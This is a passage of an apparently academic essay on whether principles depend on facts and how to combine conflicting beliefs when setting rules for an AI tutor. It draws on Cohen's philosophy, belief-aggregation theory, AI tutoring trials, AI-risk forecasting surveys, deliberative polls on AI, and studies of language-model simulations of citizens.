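Cohen (2003), in *Facts and principles*, argued that any principle that rests on a fact also rests on a further principle that does not. Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, retell his example. Someone thinks we should keep our promises because people can safely pursue their projects only when promises are kept. Asked why that matters, they say we should help people pursue their projects. They would still believe this if they learned that people manage well without promises. This second principle may rest on another fact, that people are happy only if they can pursue their projects, but that fact matters only if we should promote happiness.

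Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation includes a more basic principle, which a person would still hold if they stopped believing the fact.
3. The explanations cannot go on forever, at least for someone who clearly understands what their principles are and why they hold them.

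The chain must therefore end in a principle that rests on no facts. The tutor's rule "give full solutions on request" might rest on the belief that full solutions help pupils learn and the principle that the tutor should help them learn. That principle might rest in turn on the belief that learning gives people more control over their lives. A trial showing that full solutions don't help pupils learn would undermine the rule, but not the principle that the tutor should help them learn or anything that principle rests on.

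If Cohen is right that a party's most basic principles rest on no facts, the choice between the truth, evidence and consensus standards makes no difference to them. Each standard corrects only factual beliefs, and the basic principles do not depend on any. The choice of standard can affect only the rules people derive from those principles.

Mandle objects that specific judgements can also justify general principles, since we are often surer of a judgement about people like us than of any principle behind it. Cohen himself found it "bewildering" to ask which principles we would affirm for adults who lived only twenty-four hours. In the discussion below Mandle's essay, the philosopher Tom Hurka replied that a basic principle can explain a rule even if our confidence in the rule led us to the principle, just as gravity explains why a ball falls although we discovered gravity partly by watching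 things fall. This seems to rescue Cohen's argument, but it means that the most basic principles may not be the ones people are surest of or find easiest to agree on.

Ronzoni and Valentini accept that the chain ends in a principle that rests on no facts, but deny that this principle must be a rule for how to act. It could instead be a rule for how to choose principles, such as a rule against starting from assumptions that go beyond what we can plausibly claim to know. People who share few values might still agree on a rule of this kind, such as one for testing the tutor fairly.

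Ypi (2012) argues that Cohen's chain of explanations leads to a regress. Johannsen's *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* reports that other critics think the thesis is true but unimportant. That complaint has some force for anyone who needs a rule to act on. Cohen distinguished basic principles from "rules of regulation", which we adopt because of their likely effects. Principles for AI systems are nearly all rules of regulation. For example, a tutor cannot follow the instruction to help pupils learn until somebody decides what helps.

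Basic principles can also compete. Johannsen suggests that each has a built-in qualification, so that people ought to pursue equality, for example, to the extent that they reasonably can. Facts about cost and feasibility then affect how we put a principle into practice without changing its content. Everyone at the school might accept that pupils should learn and have some free time, and still need to know how much pupils learn from an extra hour of struggle.

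Cohen's treatment of an objection to utilitarianism, which Johannsen discusses, shows how to find out which disagreements depend on the facts. Some people oppose utilitarianism because acting on it might one day lead to slavery, so proof that it never would should satisfy them. Others object that even if slavery did maximize happiness, that would be no good reason to introduce it, and such proof would not answer their objection. The school could similarly ask parents who oppose full solutions whether they would still object if the solutions turned out to help. A trial could settle the disagreement with parents who say no, but not with those who would still object, perhaps because they think handing over answers is dishonest.

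### Agreement for opposite reasons

People can also agree on a derived rule while disagreeing about the facts, but this kind of agreement can be misleading. Suppose that a sure option gives Ann and Ben 5 each. A new rule would give Ann 10 if some hypothesis is true and Ben 10 if it is false, and nothing otherwise. Ann's credence in the hypothesis is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2, so they expect the following from the new rule:

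Ann: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

Ben: (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 10) = 8

Both prefer the new rule to the sure option. But if they shared a credence p, Ann would expect 10p and Ben 10(1 − p). These always add up to 10, so they could not both expect more than 5. Ann and Ben agree only because each expects to win and the other to lose.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls this *spurious unanimity*. In his example, a poor country is considering a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring so much trade that it will end a way of life they regard as backward. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Everyone wants the bridge, but for opposing reasons. Mongin concludes that the unanimous preference should not count in the bridge's favour,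 although the bridge might still be a good idea.

The evidence standard is especially open to this problem. Parties who all believe the truth, or what the experts agree on, have the same beliefs about the hypothesis, so they could not both favour Ann and Ben's rule. Under the evidence standard, people with access to different evidence may have different corrected beliefs, as Ruth and her neighbour did. A theorist who finds that their parties agree should therefore check whether they would still agree after sharing what they know.

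Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the old way of life to end but only tolerates making the poor more comfortable, because it fears that they will become politically demanding. The other group wants the poor to be more comfortable and regrets losing the old way of life. Mongin would not want the observer to endorse their shared preference for the bridge either.

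This is harder to accept if we want rules that people with different values can live with, since they will usually accept a rule for different reasons. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers bananas with two people who bet on the price of oil. The first pair can swap fruit and both be better off, because tastes cannot be wrong. The bettors cannot both be right about the odds, so their agreement depends on somebody's mistake, and minimal idealization is supposed to correct mistakes.

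### Counting agreement only where beliefs are shared

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. They can't both be right, so at least one is badly overconfident. It would be odd to say that society should approve of the duel because both prefer it.

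Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose respecting a unanimous preference only if everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of the options. This solves a problem that had troubled economists since the 1970s. Economists wanted to combine everyone's values and beliefs into a single ranking that maximizes expected value, but when people differ in both, a ranking that respects every unanimous preference has to copy one person's values or beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proved that under their weaker condition the ranking can take account of everyone, using a weighted sum of people's values and a weighted average of their credences. If Ann and Ben count equally, the new rule is worth 10 in total whether or not the hypothesis is true, the same as the sure option.

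The remedy ignores some agreement that seems sound. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, Ruth's party and her neighbour's both prefer hints first to full solutions, but the condition does not count their agreement because they disagree about the odds. The 2013 paper by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposes a looser test, which counts a unanimous preference if at least one shared credence would lead everyone to it. In one of its examples, a computer scientist who is 90% confident in her start-up company sells half the profits to an investor who is only 30% confident. Either credence would justify the deal for both of them, so the deal does not depend on their disagreement. Ann and Ben fail this test, but Ruth and her neighbour pass because any shared credence between 0.2 and 0.8 would lead both to choose hints first.

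The looser test is easier to apply because nobody needs to find out what people actually believe. But the shared credence can be one that nobody holds. Gilboa and colleagues defend this on the grounds that if each person might be wrong, they might all be wrong. That argument is reasonable when very little is known. For hypothetical agreement, though, it would be better to require a credence that the evidence does not rule out. Otherwise, a belief that has already been refuted could be used to justify an agreement.

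### When averaging loses information

Mongin had anticipated the idea of counting only agreement on shared beliefs, and found a problem with it. Suppose that an urn contains one white ball for every nine black ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 0.1, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both answer 0.1, the average is 0.1, but the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even. The two people would work this out themselves if they heard each other's answers.

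Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, describe a related problem called *complementary ignorance*. Suppose three horses are equally likely to win a race. One person learns privately that the first horse lost, and another that the second lost. Both now give the third horse a credence of 0.5, so they agree on the odds of a bet on it and the remedy applies. But together they know that the third horse won. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) notes that a geometric average, which multiplies credences instead of adding them, avoids this mistake, because a horse that either person has ruled out gets a credence of zero, which leaves only the third.

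Ordinary averaging also gives different results depending on whether we average before or after taking account of new evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben read a study whose result is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Ann's credence rises from 0.8 to about 0.89 and Ben's from 0.2 to about 0.33, for an average of about 0.61. If we had averaged first and then taken account of the study, the average would have risen from 0.5 to about 0.67.

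Pivato and Tchouante conclude that combining people's beliefs and weighing their interests are separate problems, and that we should not expect one theorem to solve both. This separation fits minimal idealization, because a theorist can first decide what the evidence supports and then ask which rules the parties would accept.

### What trials of AI tutors have found

For the school, the evidence includes several recent trials, which seem to conflict. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand pupils, by class, at a high school in Turkey to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. Compared with books, the ordinary chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%.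 But on a later exam without help, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used books, and pupils who had received hints scored about the same.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (Martín De Simone and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of an ordinary chatbot with about 800 secondary pupils in Nigeria. Pupils randomly chosen for six weeks of after-school English sessions with the chatbot and a teacher scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the others. The others had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching.

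In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics students at Harvard learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a well-designed class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. The researchers instructed the tutor to reveal one step at a time, and they tested the students straight afterwards.

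The trials compared different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Only the Turkish trial compared answers with hints, so it is the most relevant to the school, and its results count against giving full solutions on request. But it took place at one school, and its chatbot used a 2023 model that solved only about half of the practice problems correctly. Some of the harm may have come from wrong answers, which current models would rarely give. In many older experiments, beginners also learned more from studying worked solutions than from struggling with problems alone. Well-informed researchers could still disagree about whether full solutions from a current tutor help or harm.

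### Averages and credible ranges

Suppose that the school consults three researchers, whose credences that full solutions help are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. With the scores used earlier, the three principles have these expected scores:

| Researcher's credence | Full solutions on request | No full solutions | Hints first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 8 |

The school could average the credences, which gives 0.4 and favours hints first. Averaging always gives an answer, and one eccentric expert cannot easily change it if the panel is large. With a small panel, an expert may be tempted to exaggerate, a problem that *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) studies. If the school had asked only two researchers, with credences of 0.1 and 0.35, the average of 0.225 would have favoured hints first. The more sceptical researcher could have got full solutions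 banned by reporting 0 instead of 0.1, which would have lowered the average to 0.175.

The school could instead accept only conclusions that hold across the whole range of credible beliefs. "Hints first" scores higher than "full solutions on request" in every row, so all three researchers can agree to reject the latter. They cannot agree on whether to choose "hints first" or "no full solutions", because the most sceptical researcher slightly prefers "no full solutions". This method shows what the experts have settled, but it often leaves a choice open, and each expert who widens the range can leave more choices open.

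*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that treating shared doubt as a kind of agreement can be a mistake, even when everyone has the same range of beliefs. Two politicians are considering a reform. In one state of the world, it is worth 30 to the first and −70 to the second, and in the other state the values are reversed. The status quo is worth 0 to each. Both think the chance of the first state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The first politician expects 10 from the reform if the chance is 0.8, and the second expects 10 if it is 0.2, so neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good. But the reform's combined value to them is −40 in either state. Their shared reluctance is spurious in the same way as Ann and Ben's agreement, because each is thinking of the odds that would favour them.

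Kurata and Nakamura think that when people want the same outcomes, their doubts should count. Suppose the reform would now be worth 30 to both politicians in the first state and −70 to both in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state is at least 70% likely. One politician puts the chance of the first state between 60% and 80%, and the other puts it between 20% and 30%. Neither is willing to endorse the reform, but someone who kept only the 80% figure would recommend it. Kurata and Nakamura's rule prevents this by requiring every combination of the individuals' credible beliefs to contribute to the collective range. A school that listened only to the most optimistic researcher would break the rule.

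The experts' own range may also be too narrow. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) discusses a decision maker who doubts the experts' overall competence so much that she rejects an option they all favour. Rejecting it could be reasonable if, for example, three researchers all expected full solutions to help, but each gave an explanation that the other two thought impossible.

### Conditional principles and review dates

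The school could agree now on what to do once it knows more. For example, it could adopt a hints-first policy and switch to giving full solutions on request if a good trial shows that this improves exam results. Ruth and her neighbour could both accept this plan without settling their disagreement, because they would want the same thing if they knew the result.

Thomas Pogge distinguishes facts that a principle mentions from facts that must hold for it to apply. A conditional principle mentions the facts it depends on, so people can adopt it before they know those facts. But it has to mention something they can observe. *How Insensitive*, a critique of Cohen, argues that rewriting a principle in the form "If F, then P" is trivial and explains nothing. Likewise, the school gains little by agreeing to give full solutions if they help. It needs to specify the test, how long after the lessons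 pupils will take it, and how much they must improve. To choose how strong the result must be, the school also has to decide which mistake would be worse.

A weak study may not be worth following at all. Suppose that the school begins with even odds that full solutions help, and that a study has the same chance of giving the right answer either way. If the school follows the study's verdict, it scores 10 when the study is right and 0 when it is wrong:

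Follow a study that is right 80% of the time: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

Follow a study that is right 90% of the time: (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 0) = 9

Hints first already scores 8, so the school should ignore the first study's verdict and keep its current rule.

Conditional principles can also be hidden bets. The rule that Ann and Ben liked, for example, paid Ann if the hypothesis was true and Ben if it was false. Suppose a software company and a teachers' union agree that the winner of next year's trial will control the school's homework budget. They may both accept because each expects to win. If an even split is worth more than half as much to each side as controlling the whole budget, they cannot both prefer this deal to a split unless they disagree about the odds of winning.

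The remaining option is to adopt a default with a review date. Hints first is a sensible default for the tutor because it does fairly well whether full solutions help or harm, and the school can easily change it. With the scores used here, it scores 2 lower than the best principle for as long as it stays in place. A fixed review date keeps the default from becoming permanent just because everyone has got used to it.

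A date alone will not produce evidence, though. If every class uses hints first for a year, the school will learn nothing about full solutions. It could let some randomly chosen classes have full solutions that year and compare their exam results with those of the other classes. One school has too few classes to detect a modest effect, so a developer would probably have to combine results from many schools.

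### How slowly forecasters come to agree

Research on forecasting suggests that the school could wait a long time for the experts to talk it over and agree. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants were experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They went through four stages of discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

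*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the participants exchanged millions of words but hardly converged. They disagreed most about AI, where the experts estimated a much higher risk of extinction than the superforecasters did. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute then brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it to find out what was causing the disagreement.

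Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. For the results that language models achieved on three tests, the experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. An average of the two groups' forecasts would have been less accurate than the experts' alone. These results are a reason not to assume that the truth lies midway between the groups, though three tests of short-term progress do not show which group is right about extinction.

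The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public every month, in a project introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave about nine months apart. They predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. But 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, and while 15% moved up by more than that, 11% moved down. Nine months of rapid progress therefore did not move everyone in the same direction. The people who stayed within one point may still have responded to the evidence, because one point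 is a large step on this scale.

Experts and superforecasters are now fairly close on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The median expert also gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Conditional forecasts like these suit conditional principles, because people can agree on precautions for rapid progress without agreeing on how likely it is.

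The public and the experts also disagree about whether AI will make people better at solving problems, a question closer to the school's own. In the earlier survey, 72.7% of experts expected it to do so over the next 20 years, but only 48.6% of the public did. Researchers may take years to make up their minds about the tutor, and parents may therefore remain doubtful long after that. The school would do better to set its review for the end of the school year and decide now which exam results would make it change the rule.

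## How surveys and citizens' panels have estimated informed opinion

A parent who distrusts an AI tutor may know less than researchers do, or may want something different for their child. Since the 1990s, social scientists have tried to tell these explanations apart by estimating what people would think if they were better informed. They have to decide what "better informed" means, so they apply a standard for correcting beliefs, usually without naming it.

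### Raising everyone's score on a knowledge test

Political scientists often hoped that ignorance did little damage to public opinion as a whole, because uninformed people's errors would cancel out. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, found that they often do not. He used policy questions from the American National Election Studies, which interviewed about 2,000 people in 1988 and nearly 2,500 in 1992. The interviewers also asked factual questions about politics, such as which party controlled the House of Representatives. With these data, a researcher can simulate a fully informed public in three steps:

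1. Fit a statistical model that predicts people's opinions from their knowledge scores, their personal characteristics (such as age, income and education) and the interactions between the two.
2. Raise everyone's knowledge score to the maximum and leave their other characteristics alone.
3. Use the model to predict each person's opinion again, and add up the results.

The interactions let the same knowledge affect people differently. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a school asks 100 parents whether they support full solutions and gives them a quiz about research on learning.

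| Parents | Support among low scorers | Support among high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Home in the evenings | 40% of 20 parents | 30% of 40 parents |
| At work in the evenings | 70% of 30 parents | 50% of 10 parents |

Overall, 46 of the 100 parents support full solutions. If all of them had the opinions of high scorers in their own group, support would fall to 38%:

(60 × 0.3) + (40 × 0.5) = 38

Polling only the high scorers would give 34%. That figure is too low because few parents who work in the evenings score high, so the poll would give their concerns too little weight.

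Althaus found that the American public can seem more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. In 1996, Larry Bartels had applied a similar method to voting. Across the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, he estimated that individual voters deviated from their fully informed choices by about ten percentage points on average. Much of this deviation cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

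Ignorance also affects whose opinions a survey records. Althaus's *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* found that poorly informed people chose "no opinion" more often and answered more randomly when they did give a view. Because well-informed people tend to be richer, surveys can exaggerate support for conservative economic policies.

The method's main weakness is that something the survey did not measure may explain both what people know and what they think. Perhaps the ten high scorers who work in the evenings love mathematics, and this led them both to read about research on learning and to oppose full solutions. If so, teaching the other evening workers the same facts might not change any of their minds.

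In 2001 Martin Gilens avoided this problem by giving some randomly chosen people a fact, for example that foreign aid takes up less than 1% of the American federal budget, and comparing their views with those of people who had not received it. Random selection makes hidden traits about equally common in both groups, so they are unlikely to explain a difference in opinion. Gilens found that such facts changed people's views on policy, and that tests of general political knowledge did not adequately capture the effect. The effect was largest among people who already knew most about politics, so someone with full marks on a general test can still lack a fact that would change their mind.

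The truth, evidence and consensus standards give the same answers to these tests, since nobody seriously disputes facts such as which party controls the House. When the simulation raises a person's score, it gives them the opinions of similar people who do well on the test, including any mistakes those people share, so it does not give them the truth about a policy. This is closest to the evidence standard, though a test about politicians is a poor measure of whether someone has considered the evidence on schools.

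Jane Mansbridge, quoted in Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, defines people's interests as the preferences they would have with perfect information, including what they would learn by living out the consequences of each choice. This is the truth standard, which no survey taken before the choice can meet.

### Economists as the benchmark

Bryan Caplan used the opinions of economists instead of the political quiz. His paper for the Mercatus Center describes a 1996 survey in which 1,510 members of the public and 250 professional economists answered the same questions about the economy. He used the answers to estimate what ordinary people would believe if they had an economist's training but kept their own income, job security and political outlook.

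The two groups disagreed widely. In *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, Caplan (2002) concluded that economists' self-interest, as well-paid people with secure jobs, did not explain the whole difference. Their political ideology and party loyalties did not explain it either. In an essay for Cato Unbound, an online magazine, Caplan concluded that voters' errors about economics compound rather than cancel out.

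This calculation applies a loose version of the consensus standard. It uses the economists' average opinion, so unlike a strict version, it produces an "informed" answer even when they are divided. Hidden traits are a problem here too, since people who choose to study economics may already have thought differently from other people before they began. Caplan's results are strong evidence that the public and economists disagree for reasons other than money and party, but weaker evidence that the economists are right.

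### Briefing real people

In *deliberative polling*, which James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a sample of the public, give the participants balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Researchers therefore don't have to use the opinions of better-informed people to infer what others would think if they knew more.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method to ask what principles should guide AI chatbots' dealings with users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes four separate polls, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,545 participants in total. The participants considered 38 proposals, with arguments for and against them, and questioned panels of experts with competing views. An advisory committee vetted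 the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. Another 1,108 people answered both surveys without taking part in the discussions.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by between 4.1 points in Brazil and 8.8 in Spain. People who had never used chatbots began with more cautious views about the rules, such as whether chatbots should be allowed to be offensive, but the views of users and non-users generally grew closer.

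The comparison group makes it more likely that the discussions caused these changes, but it is an imperfect control. Only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the comparison group completed the second survey. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may also be unusually willing to change their minds.

One change bears on the school's tutor. Participants became less likely to agree that chatbots will make students lose the ability to think critically, with agreement falling by 7.1 points in Brazil but by only 0.7 in the United States. Even an excellent briefing in 2023 could not have included the results of the Turkish trial, published later, in which pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in an exam without it. That trial measured mathematics marks, not critical thinking, so it does not show that the participants were wrong,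 but it is the kind of evidence they would have wanted.

### A large change of mind in Taiwan

The largest recorded shift in opinion on an AI rule in these polls comes from Taiwan. In March 2024, 447 people met online to discuss how large internet platforms should use AI to deal with false or misleading information. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the project team wrote an issue manual with arguments for and against each proposal. Seven scholars and experts advised on the manual and recommended speakers. The organisers found most participants by sending 200,000 random text messages, which drew 1,760 valid replies.

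| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the AI algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| Government suspends AI systems that break information standards until someone corrects them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Government heavily fines platforms whose misuse of AI damages reliable information | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| An independent civic group oversees fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |

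Support fell for most of the stricter proposals, but only disclosure lost a large part of its majority. Participants also found the issues more complicated than they had expected. They learned only a few facts, with their average score on a knowledge quiz rising from about 3.5 correct answers to 4.0. Hearing objections to disclosure probably mattered more than correcting the kind of errors the quiz tested.

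About 88% of the participants had a college education. The ministry weighted the results by sex, age and region, which would not correct for this. The figures are therefore better evidence that informed discussion can weaken support for a popular rule than of exactly how much support the rule would have if the Taiwanese public were informed.

### Balance and the weight of evidence

Deliberative polls come closer to the evidence standard than statistical simulation does, because real people receive information they can understand in the time available. The organisers choose that information. When a question is unsettled, they usually present arguments on both sides. This protects participants from a one-sided briefing but does not tell them how strong each side's evidence is.

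Suppose the evidence supports a credence of only 0.1 that full solutions help pupils learn. Parents who read a briefing with two good arguments for full solutions and two against might end up with a credence of 0.5. With the scores used earlier for the tutor, they would then choose hints first, but at a credence of 0.1 they would choose no full solutions. To meet the evidence standard, a briefing therefore has to include how confident researchers are as well as each side's arguments.

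Errors of this kind can spread, because researchers have begun judging AI systems by the polls. *DeliberationBench* (2026) combines a randomized experiment on how language models influence users' views with the results of four large American polls held between 2019 and 2023. It rates a model's influence higher the more closely it resembles the effect of deliberation. This would help expose a model that pushes users towards extreme opinions. But users who learned from a model about a trial published in 2025 might move away from the result of a 2023 poll and still be better informed.

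More recent polls have dealt with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed them in a forum backed by Meta, Microsoft and other companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefings for balance and accuracy, and some also served as experts. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to fit their culture and, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), preferred agents to ask users about it rather than guess from their location or language. People can agree on safeguards like these without first settling how often agents make mistakes.

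### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members than a deliberative poll and asks them to write recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in which 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI in November 2025. The centre organised it with the University of Geneva, and the association Demoscan designed the process. A professor from the centre gave the introductory talk, and two members of the Swiss parliament and a speaker from a civic technology group also took part. The assembly produced 20 proposals, including a new federal office for AI and a label for work made by humans.

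In an exit survey, members reported a more favourable view of AI than before. The assembly did not measure their support for each proposal before and after, so its results cannot show which rules they would have rejected without the briefings. People with a university-level education made up 44% of the 734 who answered an initial questionnaire and 49% of those willing to attend. The organisers adjusted the draw to compensate, and the final share was 37.5%.

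Missions Publiques (2024) published the conclusions of 60 Belgians chosen by lot, who discussed AI over three months. In Ireland, a jury of 24 made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposals on how local government should use AI. Assemblies like these can show what a varied group can agree on after learning about a subject. They are too small to estimate precisely what an informed population would think, but members who write their own proposals may come up with rules that no survey would have asked about.

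### Paying people to work out what they want

A briefing helps only if people pay attention to it, and a single member of a large panel may have little incentive to do so because they have little influence on the result. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, looked for incentives that would lead people to reveal the preferences they would have after processing the information available to them. Their goal is close to a formal version of the evidence standard that accounts for the effort of becoming informed.

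In one simple panel design, members predict the margin of the vote before they vote. The organiser pays generously for accurate predictions but does not pay anyone to vote a particular way. For example, a parent who thinks her interests resemble other parents' can predict the vote better by working out what she would want, so the payment gives her a reason to read the briefing.

The bets also make shared mistakes less likely. In a large group, the errors of parents who overestimate the value of full solutions and those who underestimate it tend to cancel, but not if all of them have read the same misleading article. A parent who expects the article to influence the others can profit by learning about its influence, however, and Camara and colleagues show that large enough rewards encourage people to gather information until their remaining errors are unrelated.

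In favourable conditions, the more general version of the design is guaranteed to select a nearly efficient option. In unfavourable ones, it is guaranteed only to do no worse than an organiser who picks whatever looked best at the outset. The theory also assumes that each person can discover how much an option is worth to them with finite effort. That is reasonable for a new phone, which a customer can try for a week, but much less so for the tutor, because a parent cannot learn the result of a trial that nobody has run, however much they read.

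### Simulating citizens with language models

Panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the participants with language models. A model receives a description of a person, answers a survey as that person might, reads a briefing and answers again. Two studies from September 2026 compared these simulations with real deliberations, and the simulations failed in both.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters discussed five areas of policy. They had five models simulate the participants, using the participants' characteristics and balanced briefings. The real participants became less hostile to the opposing party by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while those simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile by 0.50 points. Participants simulated by three other models became less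 hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real ones. Hostility hardly changed among those simulated by the fifth model.

Another test casts doubt even on the movement in the right direction. Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefings with articles on irrelevant subjects, such as the history of pasta. Hostility still fell by 0.75 points in both models they tested, more than three times the change in the real voters, and learning about policy can't explain that drop. GPT-5.1 did better on questions about policy, moving in the opposite direction from the real participants on 12 of 47, compared with four of five questions about the other party. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the real voters also talked to one another.

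Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, included the discussion and used newer models. They simulated a 2017 South Korean panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they created 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. These citizens read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The figures below give support for resuming construction among those who took a side, for the real panel and two of the models:

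| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

After the information stage, support in both models was close to support in the real panel, but it had fallen to that level while the panel's had risen. A researcher who checked only that stage could have mistaken a coincidence for a successful simulation. By the end, all six models had a majority for stopping construction.

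Most of the apparent persuasion in the simulated debates did not depend on hearing anyone else. The simulated citizens answered one another's arguments, and many changed their minds, but the final results were similar when Jang and colleagues let each citizen see only its own earlier remarks. The models also had information about how the real panel had decided, but giving the plant a fictional name did not bring any of them much closer to the panel's results. The simulation was simpler than the real event, which lasted three days and included expert presentations and moderators. A more detailed simulation might do better, but it would need testing against real people before anyone relied on it.

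Language models are better at predicting what people already want. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that models trained on citizens' stated preferences could predict which of two policies a person would prefer about 70–77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But these preferences are not corrected for false beliefs. Even a perfect model of this kind would predict only that Fred will ask for box A, which does not contain the diamond he wants.

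Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to give people arguments and points of view to consider. This use seems more promising, because people can check an argument without assuming that the simulated citizen who produced it represents anyone. But the study did not test whether the arguments cover the views real people hold, so organisers would still need to ask real people what was missing.

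### Asking about both possible answers

None of these methods meets the truth standard on an unsettled question, because a quiz, an economist or a briefing can supply only what somebody already knows. They can still help the school answer narrower questions. A statistical simulation could show whether parents who know more about learning have different views from otherwise similar parents, and a randomized test could show whether a particular finding changes people's minds. A deliberative poll could show what a sample of parents thinks after considering the evidence its organisers chose. A simulated debate could suggest arguments for the briefing.

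Even without knowing which facts are true, a panel could also estimate how fully informed parents would value the rules. The organisers could ask parents to score each rule twice, first assuming that full solutions help pupils learn and then assuming that they harm learning. The school could weight the scores by how likely it thinks each assumption is, given the trials, and update those weights later without convening the panel again. Parents might still misjudge how they would feel about each outcome. The school could check this by asking the same parents to score the rules again after a trial has produced results and their children have sat the exam.

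## Who should judge the evidence for an AI system

Somebody has to supply the credence that the school needs to combine the scores parents give each rule under the two assumptions. This is true under every standard for correcting beliefs. If the parties are supposed to believe the truth, somebody has to estimate it, because a computer can only be given an estimate. The evidence standard requires somebody to decide how much the trials prove, and the consensus standard requires somebody to decide who counts as an expert and what the experts agree on.

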